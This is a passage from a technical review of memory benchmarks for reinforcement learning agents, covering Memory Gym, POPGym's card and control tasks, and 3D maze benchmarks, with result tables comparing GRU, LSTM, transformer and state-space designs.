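The GRU's score of 115 is its average at the best point in training, with a standard deviation of 15 between runs. The score exaggerates the difference in memory because it counts repeats. The GRU scored nearly seven times as high as Transformer-XL, but the list it could manage was only about three times as long, at about fourteen commands compared with about five. The GRU's lead was much smaller in Mystery Path, where its best run reached 29 tiles and Transformer-XL's best run reached 21.

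Pleines and colleagues conclude that finite games show only part of what agents can remember. The GRU's results fit this conclusion, since it averaged at most 6.2 commands in finite Mortar Mayhem but learned lists more than twice as long in the endless version. Transformer-XL, by contrast, could remember ten commands in the finite game with reconstruction, yet got stuck at about five in the endless one. Something other than memory capacity must therefore have limited its endless score.

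### Why did Transformer-XL get stuck at five commands?

Pleines and colleagues looked for the cause in Endless Mortar Mayhem, where the gap was largest. Capacity was a possible cause, since the GRU had 4.05 million adjustable weights and Transformer-XL had 2.8 million. But a GRU cut down to 2.7 million weights was still far ahead, and changing the transformer's width, number of layers or window length didn't close the gap.

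The window was long enough in principle. It covered 256 steps, and information can travel further back by passing from layer to layer. With three layers, that gives a reach of

$$3 \times (256 - 1) + 1 = 766$$

steps. An agent doesn't need to look back to the start of the episode, because it carried out every old command again in the previous round. Even for the longest lists the GRU managed, Pleines calculates that this was only 386 steps earlier.

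Several changes to training did help. The next table converts each average score into the longest list it corresponds to.

| Change to Transformer-XL | Commands carried out | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16–17 | 5 |
| Current time step added to the query | 18 | 5 |
| Higher learning rate late in training | 25 | 6 |
| Extra training to predict the next target tile | up to 36 | 8 |
| All three | up to 47 | 9 |

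The extra training in the fourth row uses the correct answers from inside the game, so it counts as cheating on the benchmark. It was used to diagnose why the transformer stalled at five commands. With the stronger learning signal, the transformer can manage eight or nine, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the stall.

The second row tests whether the network lacked information about the current time step. Attention compares a query with the stored steps. In the first layer, the query contained only the current image, which doesn't show whether the fourth or the fifth command is due. Adding the time step to the query barely helped.

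The researchers also suspected the time labels that the network attaches to its stored steps. The endless version used 2,048 labels, compared with 512 in the finite games. When the researchers gave the finite Mortar Mayhem agent 1,024 or 2,048 labels, it completed only one or two commands. This suggested that the larger number of labels was the problem, but two other labelling methods brought no clear improvement in the endless game. With one of them, which labels steps by how long ago they happened, one run averaged 56 commands and another 16.

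They also suspected, but did not test, that the stored memories go stale. Training alternates between 512 steps of play and a network update, so in a long episode some of the stored steps come from an older version of the network, and the new version may process them incorrectly. Staleness could well limit a transformer in very long episodes, but it is a less convincing explanation for failure at five commands. Those episodes lasted only a little over 400 steps, so nothing in memory was more than one update old.

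The timing of the game suggests another explanation. By default, a command takes four steps to show and 24 to carry out. By the sixth round, the first four commands are due between 300 and 384 steps after they appeared on the screen, so their pictures have left the 256-step window. With an average score of 17, Transformer-XL typically failed in this round. It may have learned to look up the pictures, as it did in the finite game, without learning to work out the commands from its own earlier moves, which were only 124 steps back. A 512-step window would postpone the problem by only one round, which fits the finding that longer windows didn't close the gap. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

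The two networks also differ in how they learn what to store. The GRU's training passes errors back through up to 512 steps, so a mistake in one round can change how the network records the previous round's command. Transformer-XL's training doesn't pass errors back into its stored steps. Reconstruction made up for this in the finite game but didn't raise the endless score, so this difference can't fully explain the gap in endless scores either.

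### Does the endless format favour recurrent networks?

Pleines and colleagues acknowledge that the endless version of Mortar Mayhem may be easier to learn in two ways. It starts with one command instead of ten, and the agent can learn the list from its own actions as well as from the screen. Because the agent repeats the list every round, the GRU never had to keep a command for long without using it, even though its episodes ran to more than 3,000 steps. A network that rewrites its state at every step can refresh the list with each repetition. A transformer that attends to the original image of a command gets no benefit from the repetition, and that image eventually falls outside its memory window.

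Numpad is evidence against a general advantage for recurrent networks. The agent also repeats a sequence it has already performed, but the gated transformer beat the LSTM. The comparison isn't direct, because the Numpad agents used a different training algorithm and trained for up to two billion steps. Pleines and colleagues tried the same gates in their own transformer and found that they slowed it without improving its results, though they hadn't tuned the settings for the gated version.

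Results from other tasks are also hard to apply to Memory Gym. *RLBenchNet* (2025) compares networks on a range of reinforcement learning tasks and finds that only Mamba-2 and the two versions of Transformer-XL can solve long memory tasks. The GRU and LSTM learned nothing useful in the 11 × 11 Minigrid Memory maze. But both mastered a larger version of that maze when Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded them for exploring, so in *RLBenchNet* they may have failed to find the cue. Mamba-2 is also recurrent, so its success isn't evidence against recurrence.

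The LSTM's lead over a gated transformer in Endless T-Maze is weak evidence that recurrence helps in Endless Memory Gym. Shchendrigin and colleagues present the two tasks as opposites, since Endless T-Maze tests discarding cues rather than accumulating them, and the transformer probably failed there because of its training. Its low scores in both tasks may be due more to the difficulty of training it than to limited memory.

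Training agents on the finite game with lists of varying length could separate the two advantages, because the agents would sometimes get an easy list of one or two commands but would never get to rehearse. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), an earlier paper on Mortar Mayhem, had already suggested varying the number of commands during training, and Memory Gym has a setting for it. If the GRU still managed only about six commands, rehearsal would be the likelier source of its success in the endless game, whereas if it managed fourteen, the easy start would be enough to explain that success.

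## POPGym: fifteen small tasks for different uses of memory

Agents in Memory Gym have to learn to interpret images as well as to remember, whereas the observations in POPGym's fifteen small tasks are only a few numbers. Morad and colleagues wrote POPGym because most earlier benchmarks were mazes and they wanted a wider range of memory tasks. Many of the tasks are card games. Every task has an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the rewards in an episode always add up to between −1 and 1.

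The table lists what an agent has to store in each task. The last column gives Morad and colleagues' label for how much the order of events matters.

| Task | What the agent must store | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat First | One card | No |
| Repeat Previous | The most recent cards | Strongly |
| Autoencode | A whole deck | Strongly |
| Count Recall | A count for each kind of card | No |
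| Higher Lower | Which cards have gone | No |
| Multiarmed Bandit | How often each option has paid | No |
| Concentration | Values and positions of cards it has turned over | Weakly |
| Battleship | Where it has fired, and what it hit | No |
| Mine Sweeper | Cleared squares and the number of mines next to each | No |
| Pole and pendulum tasks (four) | Recent readings, to work out a missing quantity | Strongly |
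| Labyrinth Escape and Labyrinth Explore | Where it has been | Strongly |

### One card, a window of cards and a whole deck

In Repeat First, the agent receives a card marked as the first. It then receives a new card at every step and must keep naming the first card's suit. The number of decks sets the episode's length. The hard version uses sixteen decks and lasts 831 steps, one fewer than the number of cards.

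That looks like a test of very long memory for two bits of information. But Morad and colleagues count the agent's previous action as part of its observation, so the agent can simply copy its last answer. If $o_1$ is the suit of the first card and $a_t$ is the answer at step $t$, the whole strategy is

$$a_1 = o_1, \qquad a_t = a_{t-1} \ \text{ for } t > 1.$$

At each step after the first, the agent needs the answer it gave at the previous step. Each answer contains the information needed for the next, so the network never has to hold it for longer than one step. Ni and colleagues put the memory length at two because the last answer falls between the two most recent observations.

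The 2023 results suggest that some agents found this trick. A wrong answer evidently loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing among four suits scores $\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. A memoryless network averaged 0.49 on the easy version, far above the score for guessing, though its three runs differed widely. On the medium and hard versions it scored −0.39 and −0.36. Copying is fragile in long episodes because a single random answer during exploration spoils every answer after it, whereas an agent that remembers the first card can recover.

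Repeat Previous asks for the suit from $k$ steps ago. Here is a short episode with $k = 2$:

| Step | Card | Correct answer | Suits to keep for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hearts | None yet | Hearts |
| 2 | Clubs | None yet | Hearts, clubs |
| 3 | Clubs | Hearts | Clubs, clubs |
| 4 | Spades | Clubs | Clubs, spades |
| 5 | Diamonds | Clubs | Spades, diamonds |
| 6 | Hearts | Spades | Diamonds, hearts |

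The agent needs each card exactly once and can then discard it. Copying the last answer doesn't help. The agent has to keep the cards in order, because at each step every stored card moves one place closer to being the answer.

The easy, medium and hard versions set $k$ to 4, 32 and 64. At two bits a card, 64 cards hold up to 128 bits, compared with about 26 for a ballet with eight different dances. Morad and colleagues' frame-stacking agent, which received the last four observations, scored a perfect 1.00 on the easy version and −0.48 on the medium one. The perfect score suggests that the count of four includes the current card.

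In Autoencode, the agent sees the cards of a shuffled deck one at a time and then has to reproduce them. In Morad and colleagues' paper, the agent reproduces the cards in their original order, but in POPGym's documentation it does so in reverse, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 2, 1. In the original order, the agent would have to remember each card in a 52-card deck for 51 steps, which is Repeat Previous with a longer window. In reverse, it needs the last card immediately and the first one about 100 steps after seeing it.

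Agents that learn nothing score near −0.5, which implies four possible answers per card, as with suits. The suits of one deck can be arranged in about $5 \times 10^{28}$ ways, so storing their order takes about 95 bits, and the harder versions add more decks.

### Counts that change at every step

In Count Recall, the agent receives a card and a question at each step. The question names a kind of card, and the agent must answer how many of that kind it has seen. In the easy version, POPGym uses one deck and tells cards apart only by colour. An episode might begin like this:

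| Step | Card | Question | Red cards so far | Black cards so far | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Black? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Red | Black? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Black | Red? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Red | Black? | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Black | Red? | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The agent doesn't need to remember individual cards, since two running totals are enough. With two colours, it could instead track one total and the number of cards so far, because the two totals add up to that number. Other versions can distinguish four suits or thirteen ranks, which requires more totals. Shchendrigin and colleagues single out Count Recall as a task that requires continual updates.

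An episode has 51 steps, each worth up to 1/51, and an answer that is off by one incurs the same penalty as one that is off by twenty. An agent that miscounts one red card early and never corrects the total will therefore get every later question about red wrong.

Counting also helps in Higher Lower, but less directly. The agent sees a card and bets on whether the next one will be higher or lower. With a 52-card deck, a correct guess earns 1/52, a wrong guess loses 1/52, and a tie earns nothing. An agent can do fairly well from the current card alone by betting "higher" on a 3 and "lower" on a queen, but it can improve its odds by remembering which cards have already been dealt.

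It doesn't improve them by much. Suppose for simplicity that no two cards tie. With $n$ cards left, the current card is equally likely to have any rank among the $n + 1$ cards. An agent that knows exactly which cards remain then has an expected gain per guess, measured in fifty-seconds of a point, of

$$\frac{n+1}{2n} \ \text{ for odd } n, \qquad \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)} \ \text{ for even } n.$$

This is 1 for the last card but only 0.51 at the start of the deck. Over the whole deck, a perfect card counter scores 0.53 and a player with no memory scores 0.50. In 2023 the memoryless network scored 0.505 and the GRU 0.529, so the GRU had captured nearly everything that memory can add. Scores on Higher Lower therefore can't be compared directly with scores on Repeat First, where an agent can reach 1.00.

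The Multiarmed Bandit gives the agent a set of slot machines, each with its own chance of paying out. The chances change every episode, so the agent has to try the machines, remember how often each has paid and settle on a good one. A tally of wins and losses per machine would be enough, but agents seem to manage with less. One network given only the last four steps scored 0.60 on the medium version and 0.57 on the hard one, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for the GRU. Perhaps an agent that keeps playing a good machine keeps seeing that machine's results, so its behaviour preserves the information, as in Repeat First.

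### Boards with hidden contents

In Concentration, the cards lie face down and the agent turns over two at a time, looking for pairs. POPGym's default game matches cards by rank, so a second card chosen at random has a 3 in 51 chance of matching. To do better, the agent has to remember each card's rank and position.

Battleship hides the whole board. After each shot, the agent learns only where the shot landed and whether it hit. A hit earns a reward, a miss earns nothing, and firing at the same tile twice incurs a penalty. In Mine Sweeper, the agent picks a square and learns how many mines lie next to it, and picking a mine ends the game. The agent must combine the numbers from several squares to work out where the mines are. This takes reasoning as well as memory, and a low score doesn't show which the agent lacked.

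In the labyrinth tasks, the agent sees only the adjacent cells and gets a reward for reaching new cells or for finding the way out. Remembering where it has been should help, but the memoryless network beat nearly all the others on these tasks.

### Does the pole task hide positions or velocities?

The two remaining pairs of tasks come from classic control problems. In one, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced, and in the other it swings a pendulum upright. Each pair includes a version with added noise. POPGym makes the problems partially observable by hiding part of the physical state, but published descriptions disagree about which part.

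Morad and colleagues' paper says that Stateless Cartpole hides the positions, which the agent must work out from the velocities, but the code shows the positions and hides the velocities. POPGym's *Environment Quickstart* creates "a stateless cartpole environment" from a class named PositionOnlyCartPoleEasy. The current package lists Position Only Cartpole where an older release on PyPI, the public Python package repository, lists Stateless Cartpole with identical simulation speeds, so researchers have been using the same task under both names. The pendulum task also shows only positions.

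An agent can recover a hidden velocity from two successive positions, as in the robot control tasks, but to recover a hidden position it would have to know where it started and add up every velocity since then. The 2023 scores fit the easier version, in which velocity is hidden, since frame stacking, with its four observations, reached 0.99 even on the hard pole task.

A longer memory helps when readings are noisy, because the agent has to average several of them to reduce the random error. On the medium noisy pole task, frame stacking scored 0.45 and the GRU scored 0.64.

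### Thirteen designs on the same tasks

Along with the tasks, Morad and colleagues published what was then the largest comparison of memory designs in reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train each of thirteen networks three times on every task at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of $13 \times 15 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}755$ runs. Nearly all the runs lasted 15 million steps.

Their score is the max-mean episodic reward, or MMER. They averaged the reward over all episodes in each round of training, then took the highest average. A run whose rounds averaged −0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 would score 0.6. A collapse late in training therefore doesn't lower the score, and designs whose results fluctuate have an advantage. The table gives the average over all settings, with and without the labyrinths.

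| Design | How it remembers | All tasks | Without labyrinths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Recurrent, with gates | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| IndRNN | Recurrent, each unit linked over time only to itself | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | Recurrent, with gates | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Elman network | Recurrent, without gates | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| Temporal convolution | Four-step window | 0.233 | 0.219 |
| Legendre memory unit | 64-step window feeding a recurrent network | 0.229 | 0.246 |
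| Frame stacking | Four-step window | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| Fast autoregressive transformer | Running sum in place of full attention | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Fast weight programmer | Running sum in place of full attention | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| Memoryless network | None | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| Differentiable neural computer | Recurrent network with external storage | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| Memoryless network with a clock | None | 0.064 | 0.053 |
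| S4D | State-space model | −0.180 | −0.119 |

The GRU came first, 0.09 ahead of the IndRNN, but its lead shrinks to 0.02 without the labyrinths. With three runs per setting, a gap of 0.02 is not much evidence that the GRU is better.

The averages also obscure networks that do well on particular tasks. On the medium version of Repeat Previous, the Legendre memory unit scored 0.79 and the GRU −0.32. The researchers had given the Legendre unit a window of 64 steps, long enough to include the card from 32 steps ago. On the hard version, where the card lies at the edge of that window, it scored 0.19. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a network for a task like Repeat Previous.

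### Success in supervised learning did not carry over

Morad and colleagues point out that six of the designs they tested (the IndRNN, the Legendre memory unit, the fast autoregressive transformer, S4D, the differentiable neural computer and temporal convolution) had beaten the LSTM and GRU by wide margins in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. S4D had even solved a problem with sequences of 16,000 steps, but it came last on POPGym. The researchers concluded that results in supervised learning are a poor guide to results in reinforcement learning, and they left the reason open.

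The evidence for this is good within these runs, but the comparison put some of the newer designs at a disadvantage. Each network could store only 256 numbers from one step to the next. The GRU uses a state like that directly, but S4D and the two transformer-like designs store a grid of numbers, so the limit left them with a 16 × 16 grid and fewer adjustable weights. Morad and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that a much larger store would let those networks keep every observation, while the recurrent ones had to compress. That is reasonable, but it means the ranking applies only to this memory limit.

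S4D also often crashed during training because its weights grew out of control, a problem that reflects the training setup more than how much S4D can remember. The IndRNN, one of the six designs, is an exception to the rule, since it finished just ahead of the LSTM in the same table.

A later result also weakens the case against state-space models. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested a relative of S4D called the linear recurrent unit (LRU) on six of the tasks. The LRU averaged 0.458, compared with about 0.435 for a GRU.

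### Was PPO the bottleneck?

The networks with memory did little better than the one without on Autoencode and Battleship. All thirteen earned similar rewards, so Morad and colleagues suspected that the problem might be PPO rather than the memory designs.

Battleship gives them strong support. An agent that fires at the tiles row by row never hits the same tile twice, so under the published rules its score can't fall below 0. This strategy needs no memory, because each observation already includes the position of the last shot. Yet all thirteen networks scored below 0 at every difficulty, and the best results were −0.23, −0.34 and −0.37. Forgetting does not explain why they failed to find such a simple strategy. The memoryless network with a clock, which could fire at a different tile for each time step, got the best score on the easy version.

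The result on Autoencode is less clear. The GRU scored −0.28 on the easy version, which means about 36% of its answers were right. An agent would get that result by remembering seven or eight of the 52 cards and guessing the rest. The memoryless network got about 27% right, barely more than chance, so the GRU did remember some of the deck.

*Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026), a study of agents that learn from each step as it happens without storing it, paired the same kind of recurrent network with different training algorithms. One algorithm, stream AC(λ), did best on Autoencode, Concentration and Count Recall but couldn't learn Repeat First. Another, QRC(λ), learned Repeat First but failed on Autoencode and Concentration. Since the network was the same, the algorithm must have made the difference, as Morad and colleagues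 had suspected.

By contrast, *Stable Hadamard Memory* (2024) compared several memory designs on Autoencode, Battleship, Concentration and Repeat Previous. Only its own design, a grid-based memory called SHM, showed signs of learning the easy and medium versions of Autoencode and the medium and hard versions of Repeat Previous. Memory design therefore matters too, at least on those two tasks. Something besides memory may also make Autoencode hard, because agents in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), which rebuilds several of the tasks as images, did no better on it when nothing was hidden from them.

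### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent results come from Wang, He and Jin, who trained eleven network configurations for 20 million steps, with ten runs per setting. They replaced PPO with PQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action. The table compares the best score in 2023 with theirs.

| Setting | Best in 2023 | GRU in 2026 | LRU in 2026 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
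| Repeat First, medium | 1.00 | 0.66 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| Repeat First, hard | 0.97 | −0.49 | −0.59 | 0.34 |
| Repeat Previous, medium | 0.79 | −0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeat Previous, hard | 0.19 | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Mine Sweeper, easy | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mine Sweeper, medium | 0.02 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Mine Sweeper, hard | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| Noisy pole, medium | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

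Most of these scores went down, partly because the 2026 scores come from the end of training and the 2023 scores from the best round. But that difference can't account for a fall from 0.97 to 0.34. The newer study also used a different version of the tasks, which runs on graphics processors.

The LRU's results make sense given how it stores things. At each step it multiplies its state by a fixed set of factors $\Lambda$ and adds the new observation:

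$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B o_t, \quad\text{so that}\quad h_t = B o_t + \Lambda B o_{t-1} + \Lambda^2 B o_{t-2} + \dots$$

A card's effect on the LRU's state depends only on the card and its age. A card from 32 steps ago always appears in the same form, so once the rest of the network has learned to read that form, it can answer Repeat Previous at any step. In Repeat First, the age of the first card keeps changing, and hundreds of irrelevant cards are added to the state after it. A GRU can close its gate after the first card to keep the others out. The LRU can't do this because its factors don't depend on what it observes.

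A separate test by the same researchers fits this explanation. On a version of bsuite's Memory Length task, where the delay is empty, the LRU recalled the cue every time after delays of up to 512 steps. It can evidently retain a cue that long when it has nothing else to store.

The GRU's failure on the hard version of Repeat First needs another explanation, because a GRU scored 0.94 there in 2023. The cause may be shorter training segments. In 2023 the error could pass back through the whole episode, but PQN collected experience in segments of 128 steps, so most segments of an 831-step episode don't contain the first card.

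Wang, He and Jin mainly asked whether the recurrent part of the network needs training. They left it at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. The frozen LRU averaged 0.464 over the 18 settings, slightly more than the trained LRU, and the frozen GRU kept about 89% of the trained GRU's score. On these tasks, an agent seldom has to learn what to store, because a random mixture of past observations usually contains enough information and the agent only has to learn how to read it.

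That conclusion may not extend to the rest of POPGym. The study left out Autoencode, Concentration, Count Recall and the Multiarmed Bandit because of bugs in the version it used, and it didn't include Battleship or the labyrinths either. Three of its 18 settings are from Higher Lower, where every trained or frozen GRU and LRU scored about 0.50, the same as the memoryless network.

Imitation hasn't solved the missing tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ELMUR, the slot-based transformer that carried a cue for a million steps, on recordings of a GRU agent trained with PPO. On easy Autoencode it scored −0.26, the same as its teacher, so it reproduced a strategy that gets about 37% of the cards right. On easy Battleship it scored −0.79, below both the teacher's −0.35 and the −0.46 from random shots. An earlier transformer, from *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), scored about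 the same on both tasks.

Papers count POPGym's environments differently. Some count each of a task's three difficulty levels as a separate environment, so Wang, He and Jin's "18 environments" are six tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues call their collection POPGym-48 because the current package has sixteen tasks, the original fifteen plus a pole task that really does hide positions.

Agents now reliably solve the noiseless pole tasks and the easy versions of Repeat First and Repeat Previous, and at least one design solves the medium version of Repeat Previous. Scores on Higher Lower are close to their ceiling. Agents still struggle with the medium and hard versions of Mine Sweeper, Repeat Previous with a 64-step gap, and Autoencode with more than one deck, on which none of the thirteen networks tested in 2023 scored above −0.42. The best of those networks scored −0.52 on the medium version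 of Count Recall, and all thirteen scored between −0.83 and −0.85 on hard Concentration. Agents have yet to score above zero on Battleship.

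## Remembering places: maze benchmarks

In POPGym's labyrinths, a network with no memory outscored nearly all the networks that had one. Researchers still often test memory with mazes, because finding a place again requires two things that remembering a sign in a corridor doesn't. The agent sees only what is near it, so it has to combine many partial views into something like a map. It also has to keep track of where it is, since the map is little use otherwise.

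### Finding a goal and returning to it

DeepMind Lab is a first-person 3D game platform. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo et al., 2016) describes three kinds of maze with a goal. In static mazes, neither the layout nor the goal ever changes, so the agent can learn the route over many episodes and needs little memory within one. In random-goal mazes, the layout stays the same but the goal moves between episodes, so the agent has to find it once and then return to it as often as possible. In the third kind, the layout is also new in every episode, and the agent has three minutes to learn it and use it.

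An agent may not need memory to return to a goal it can see from far away. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) therefore includes an I-shaped maze with the goal hidden in an alcove in one of its four arms.

The Memory Task Suite has four goal-finding tasks modelled on the Morris water maze, a laboratory test in which a rodent swims to a hidden platform. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it earns a reward and reappears at a random place. In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained agents in small and large arenas, then tested them in medium and extra-large ones with goals in regions not used for training. In an arena with buildings and an invisible goal, an LSTM agent with an added store of past moments reached the goal faster after each reappearance. This is good evidence of memory, because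 an agent that searched afresh every time would not get faster.

### A compass in the sky

As in Searing Spotlights, an agent without landmarks has to add up its own movements to know where it is, and in a first-person maze it has to add up its turns too. If it turns by an angle $\omega_i$ and then moves forward a distance $d_i$ at step $i$, its direction and position after $t$ steps are

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \omega_i, \qquad x_t = x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i\,(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i).$$

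An error in an agent's estimate of its direction carries over into every later move. After walking ten tiles with a 10-degree error, the agent is about 1.7 tiles from its estimated position, which can be enough to put it in the wrong corridor.

DeepMind Lab shows a skyline behind the maze. Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) argue in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* that this makes it trivial for the agent to work out where it is. The agent can tell its direction from the distant skyline instead of remembering its turns. In an open arena, it can then work out its position from its direction and its distance to the walls. The empty arena in the Memory Task Suite relies on this, since the agent has only the sky to navigate by.

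"Trivial" may be too strong for a maze, where many corridors look alike and a compass doesn't show how far the agent has walked. Pasukonis and colleagues didn't compare agents with and without the skyline, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### The rules of Memory Maze

Pasukonis and colleagues built Memory Maze so that the agent would have to work out its position over time. Each episode takes place in a new maze containing three to six coloured objects. The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image whose border colour indicates which object to find. When it touches that object, it earns a reward of 1 and gets a new target at random. Touching any other object has no effect. The walls and objects stay in place throughout the episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. The score is the number of targets the agent reaches.

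An agent with a good memory can explore the maze once and then take the shortest path to each target, while an agent without memory has to search again every time. The largest maze has nine rooms of 3 × 3 tiles. If an object can stand on any of those tiles, remembering the positions of all six objects takes about 38 bits, compared with 26 for a ballet with eight different dances. Remembering only which room each object is in takes about 19 bits.

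The random layouts also make the task easier to start learning, because the agent sometimes begins close to its target and collects a reward without remembering anything. It can therefore learn to walk to a visible target first and then improve by developing memory, an intermediate step that the Active T-Maze lacks.

### How people and agents scored

The table gives average scores. The agents trained for 100 million steps, with five runs per setting. The human scores come from one person who played ten episodes in each maze size.

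| | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Episode length (steps) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Shortest paths, with a complete map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, state carried over and trained to locate objects | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

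IMPALA trains a policy directly from rewards. Dreamer first learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and then trains its policy on episodes simulated by that model. In the largest maze, the person needed about 59 steps per target, IMPALA needed 226, and the better of the two standard versions of Dreamer needed 714. Four times as much training raised IMPALA's score in that maze to 27.7, still far below the person's.

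Dreamer normally trains on 48-step pieces of an episode and resets its recurrent state to zero at the start of each piece. It is therefore never trained to use a memory more than 48 steps old. Carrying the state over from one piece to the next raised the score in every maze.

To check that memory was limiting Dreamer, Pasukonis and colleagues also trained it to predict where the objects were. Its score rose by 13 points in the 11 × 11 maze and by 16 in the 13 × 13 maze. This supports their view, but the network also learns from the extra training which details of the image matter, so better perception could explain part of the gain. In the largest maze, this version still scored lower than IMPALA, which didn't get the extra training.

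### Reading the map out of the network's memory

A low score could mean that the agent forgot the maze or that it couldn't plan a route through it. Memory Maze therefore includes a second test that needs no agent. Pasukonis and colleagues used a program that headed for random points to record 30,000 walks of 1,000 steps in each of the smallest and largest mazes. A network learns to predict the images in these recordings. The researchers then freeze it and train a separate network, called a probe, to locate the walls or the objects from the frozen network's internal state.

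The probe also receives the walker's true position and direction. Its score covers only the second half of each walk, because the early steps don't reveal enough of the maze. A probe attached to an untrained network did only slightly better than a constant guess, so a good result has to come from what the network learned to store.

| What the probe reads | Walls correct, 9 × 9 | Walls correct, 15 × 15 | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
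|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| The current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Dreamer's world model, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| A network trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

The percentages for walls look high because many tiles are the same in every maze. Dreamer's world model closed 62% of the gap between the memoryless score and a perfect map in the small maze, but only 8% in the large one. In the large maze it did better with objects, cutting the memoryless error by 40%.

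Even the network trained on the answers got 11.5% of the large maze's tiles wrong. Some of these errors may be due to walks that missed part of the maze rather than to forgetting, since the recorded walks are a quarter as long as a normal episode there.

Other researchers have since used Memory Maze to test networks that predict video. In *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025), the network receives video of a walk through the maze and must then reproduce the views in reverse order as the walker retraces its steps to the start. The network also receives the walker's position with each image, so the task tests memory for views but not position tracking. *Hierarchical Spatiotemporal World Modeling with Content-Adaptive Spatial Addressing* (2026) measures position tracking and finds that the error in a network's estimate of its position builds up as the walk gets longer.

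### Storing the maze in the weights

*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) introduced R2I, which replaces the recurrent part of Dreamer's world model with a state-space model. After 400 million training steps, R2I beat the human score in every maze except the largest. Gupta and colleagues later found that their summarizing transformer did as well in the smallest maze as one that kept the full history.

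The best recent results come from an agent that keeps training while it plays. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) start each test episode with a fresh copy of a trained agent. At every step, they update the copy's weights on a mixture of old training data and its observations from the current maze. The weights therefore come to store facts about the maze that an agent would normally hold in its recurrent state or its window.

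The updates raised R2I's score in the largest maze from 42.0 to 54.1, or 80% of the human score. In the 13 × 13 maze, its score rose from 60.1 to 63.0, compared with 55.5 for the human player. The benefit grew as the agent gathered experience. By the end of a 4,000-step episode in the largest maze, R2I was earning 53.7% more reward per step than without the updates. The updates also retrain the policy for the current maze, so better memory may not account for the whole gain.

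Burchi and colleagues also built a flat version, Memory Maze 2D, in which the agent sees a 3 × 3 block of tiles from above and moves up, down, left or right. The table gives scores for its 15 × 15 maze. DreamerV3 is a newer version of Dreamer, and TWISTER uses a transformer as its world model.

| Agent | Fixed weights | Weights updated during play |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 46.2 | 185.0 |
| TWISTER | 72.0 | 240.1 |
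| R2I | 171.6 | 244.3 |
| Human | 201.0 | – |
| Shortest paths | 311.4 | – |

With updates, R2I beat the person in the flat maze but not in the 3D one. In the flat maze, "up" always means the same direction and every successful move covers exactly one tile, so some of the agent's shortfall in 3D probably comes from having to interpret images and track its position. The comparison also slightly favors the agent, because the person did worse in the flat maze, reaching 65% of the shortest-path score compared with 77% in 3D.

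Some newer worlds are much bigger. *ForagerSim* (2026) includes a world named after the 15 × 15 Memory Maze, where a PPO agent scored 309, Dreamer 320 and a person 339. In a world of ten fenced houses, the PPO agent scored 366, Dreamer 2,292 and the person 3,452.

### Can an agent just follow the wall?

Morad and colleagues object to maze benchmarks because an agent can explore many mazes without remembering anything. In a maze with no loops, an agent that follows one wall will eventually reach every part. Loops can trap a strict wall-follower, but a trained agent usually acts with some randomness, which can free it. Morad and colleagues also cite a proof that an agent can explore any maze while storing no more than two past locations. Some designers had already tried to discourage wall-following. For example, the mazes in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*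 (2018) include a penalty of 0.2 for this purpose.

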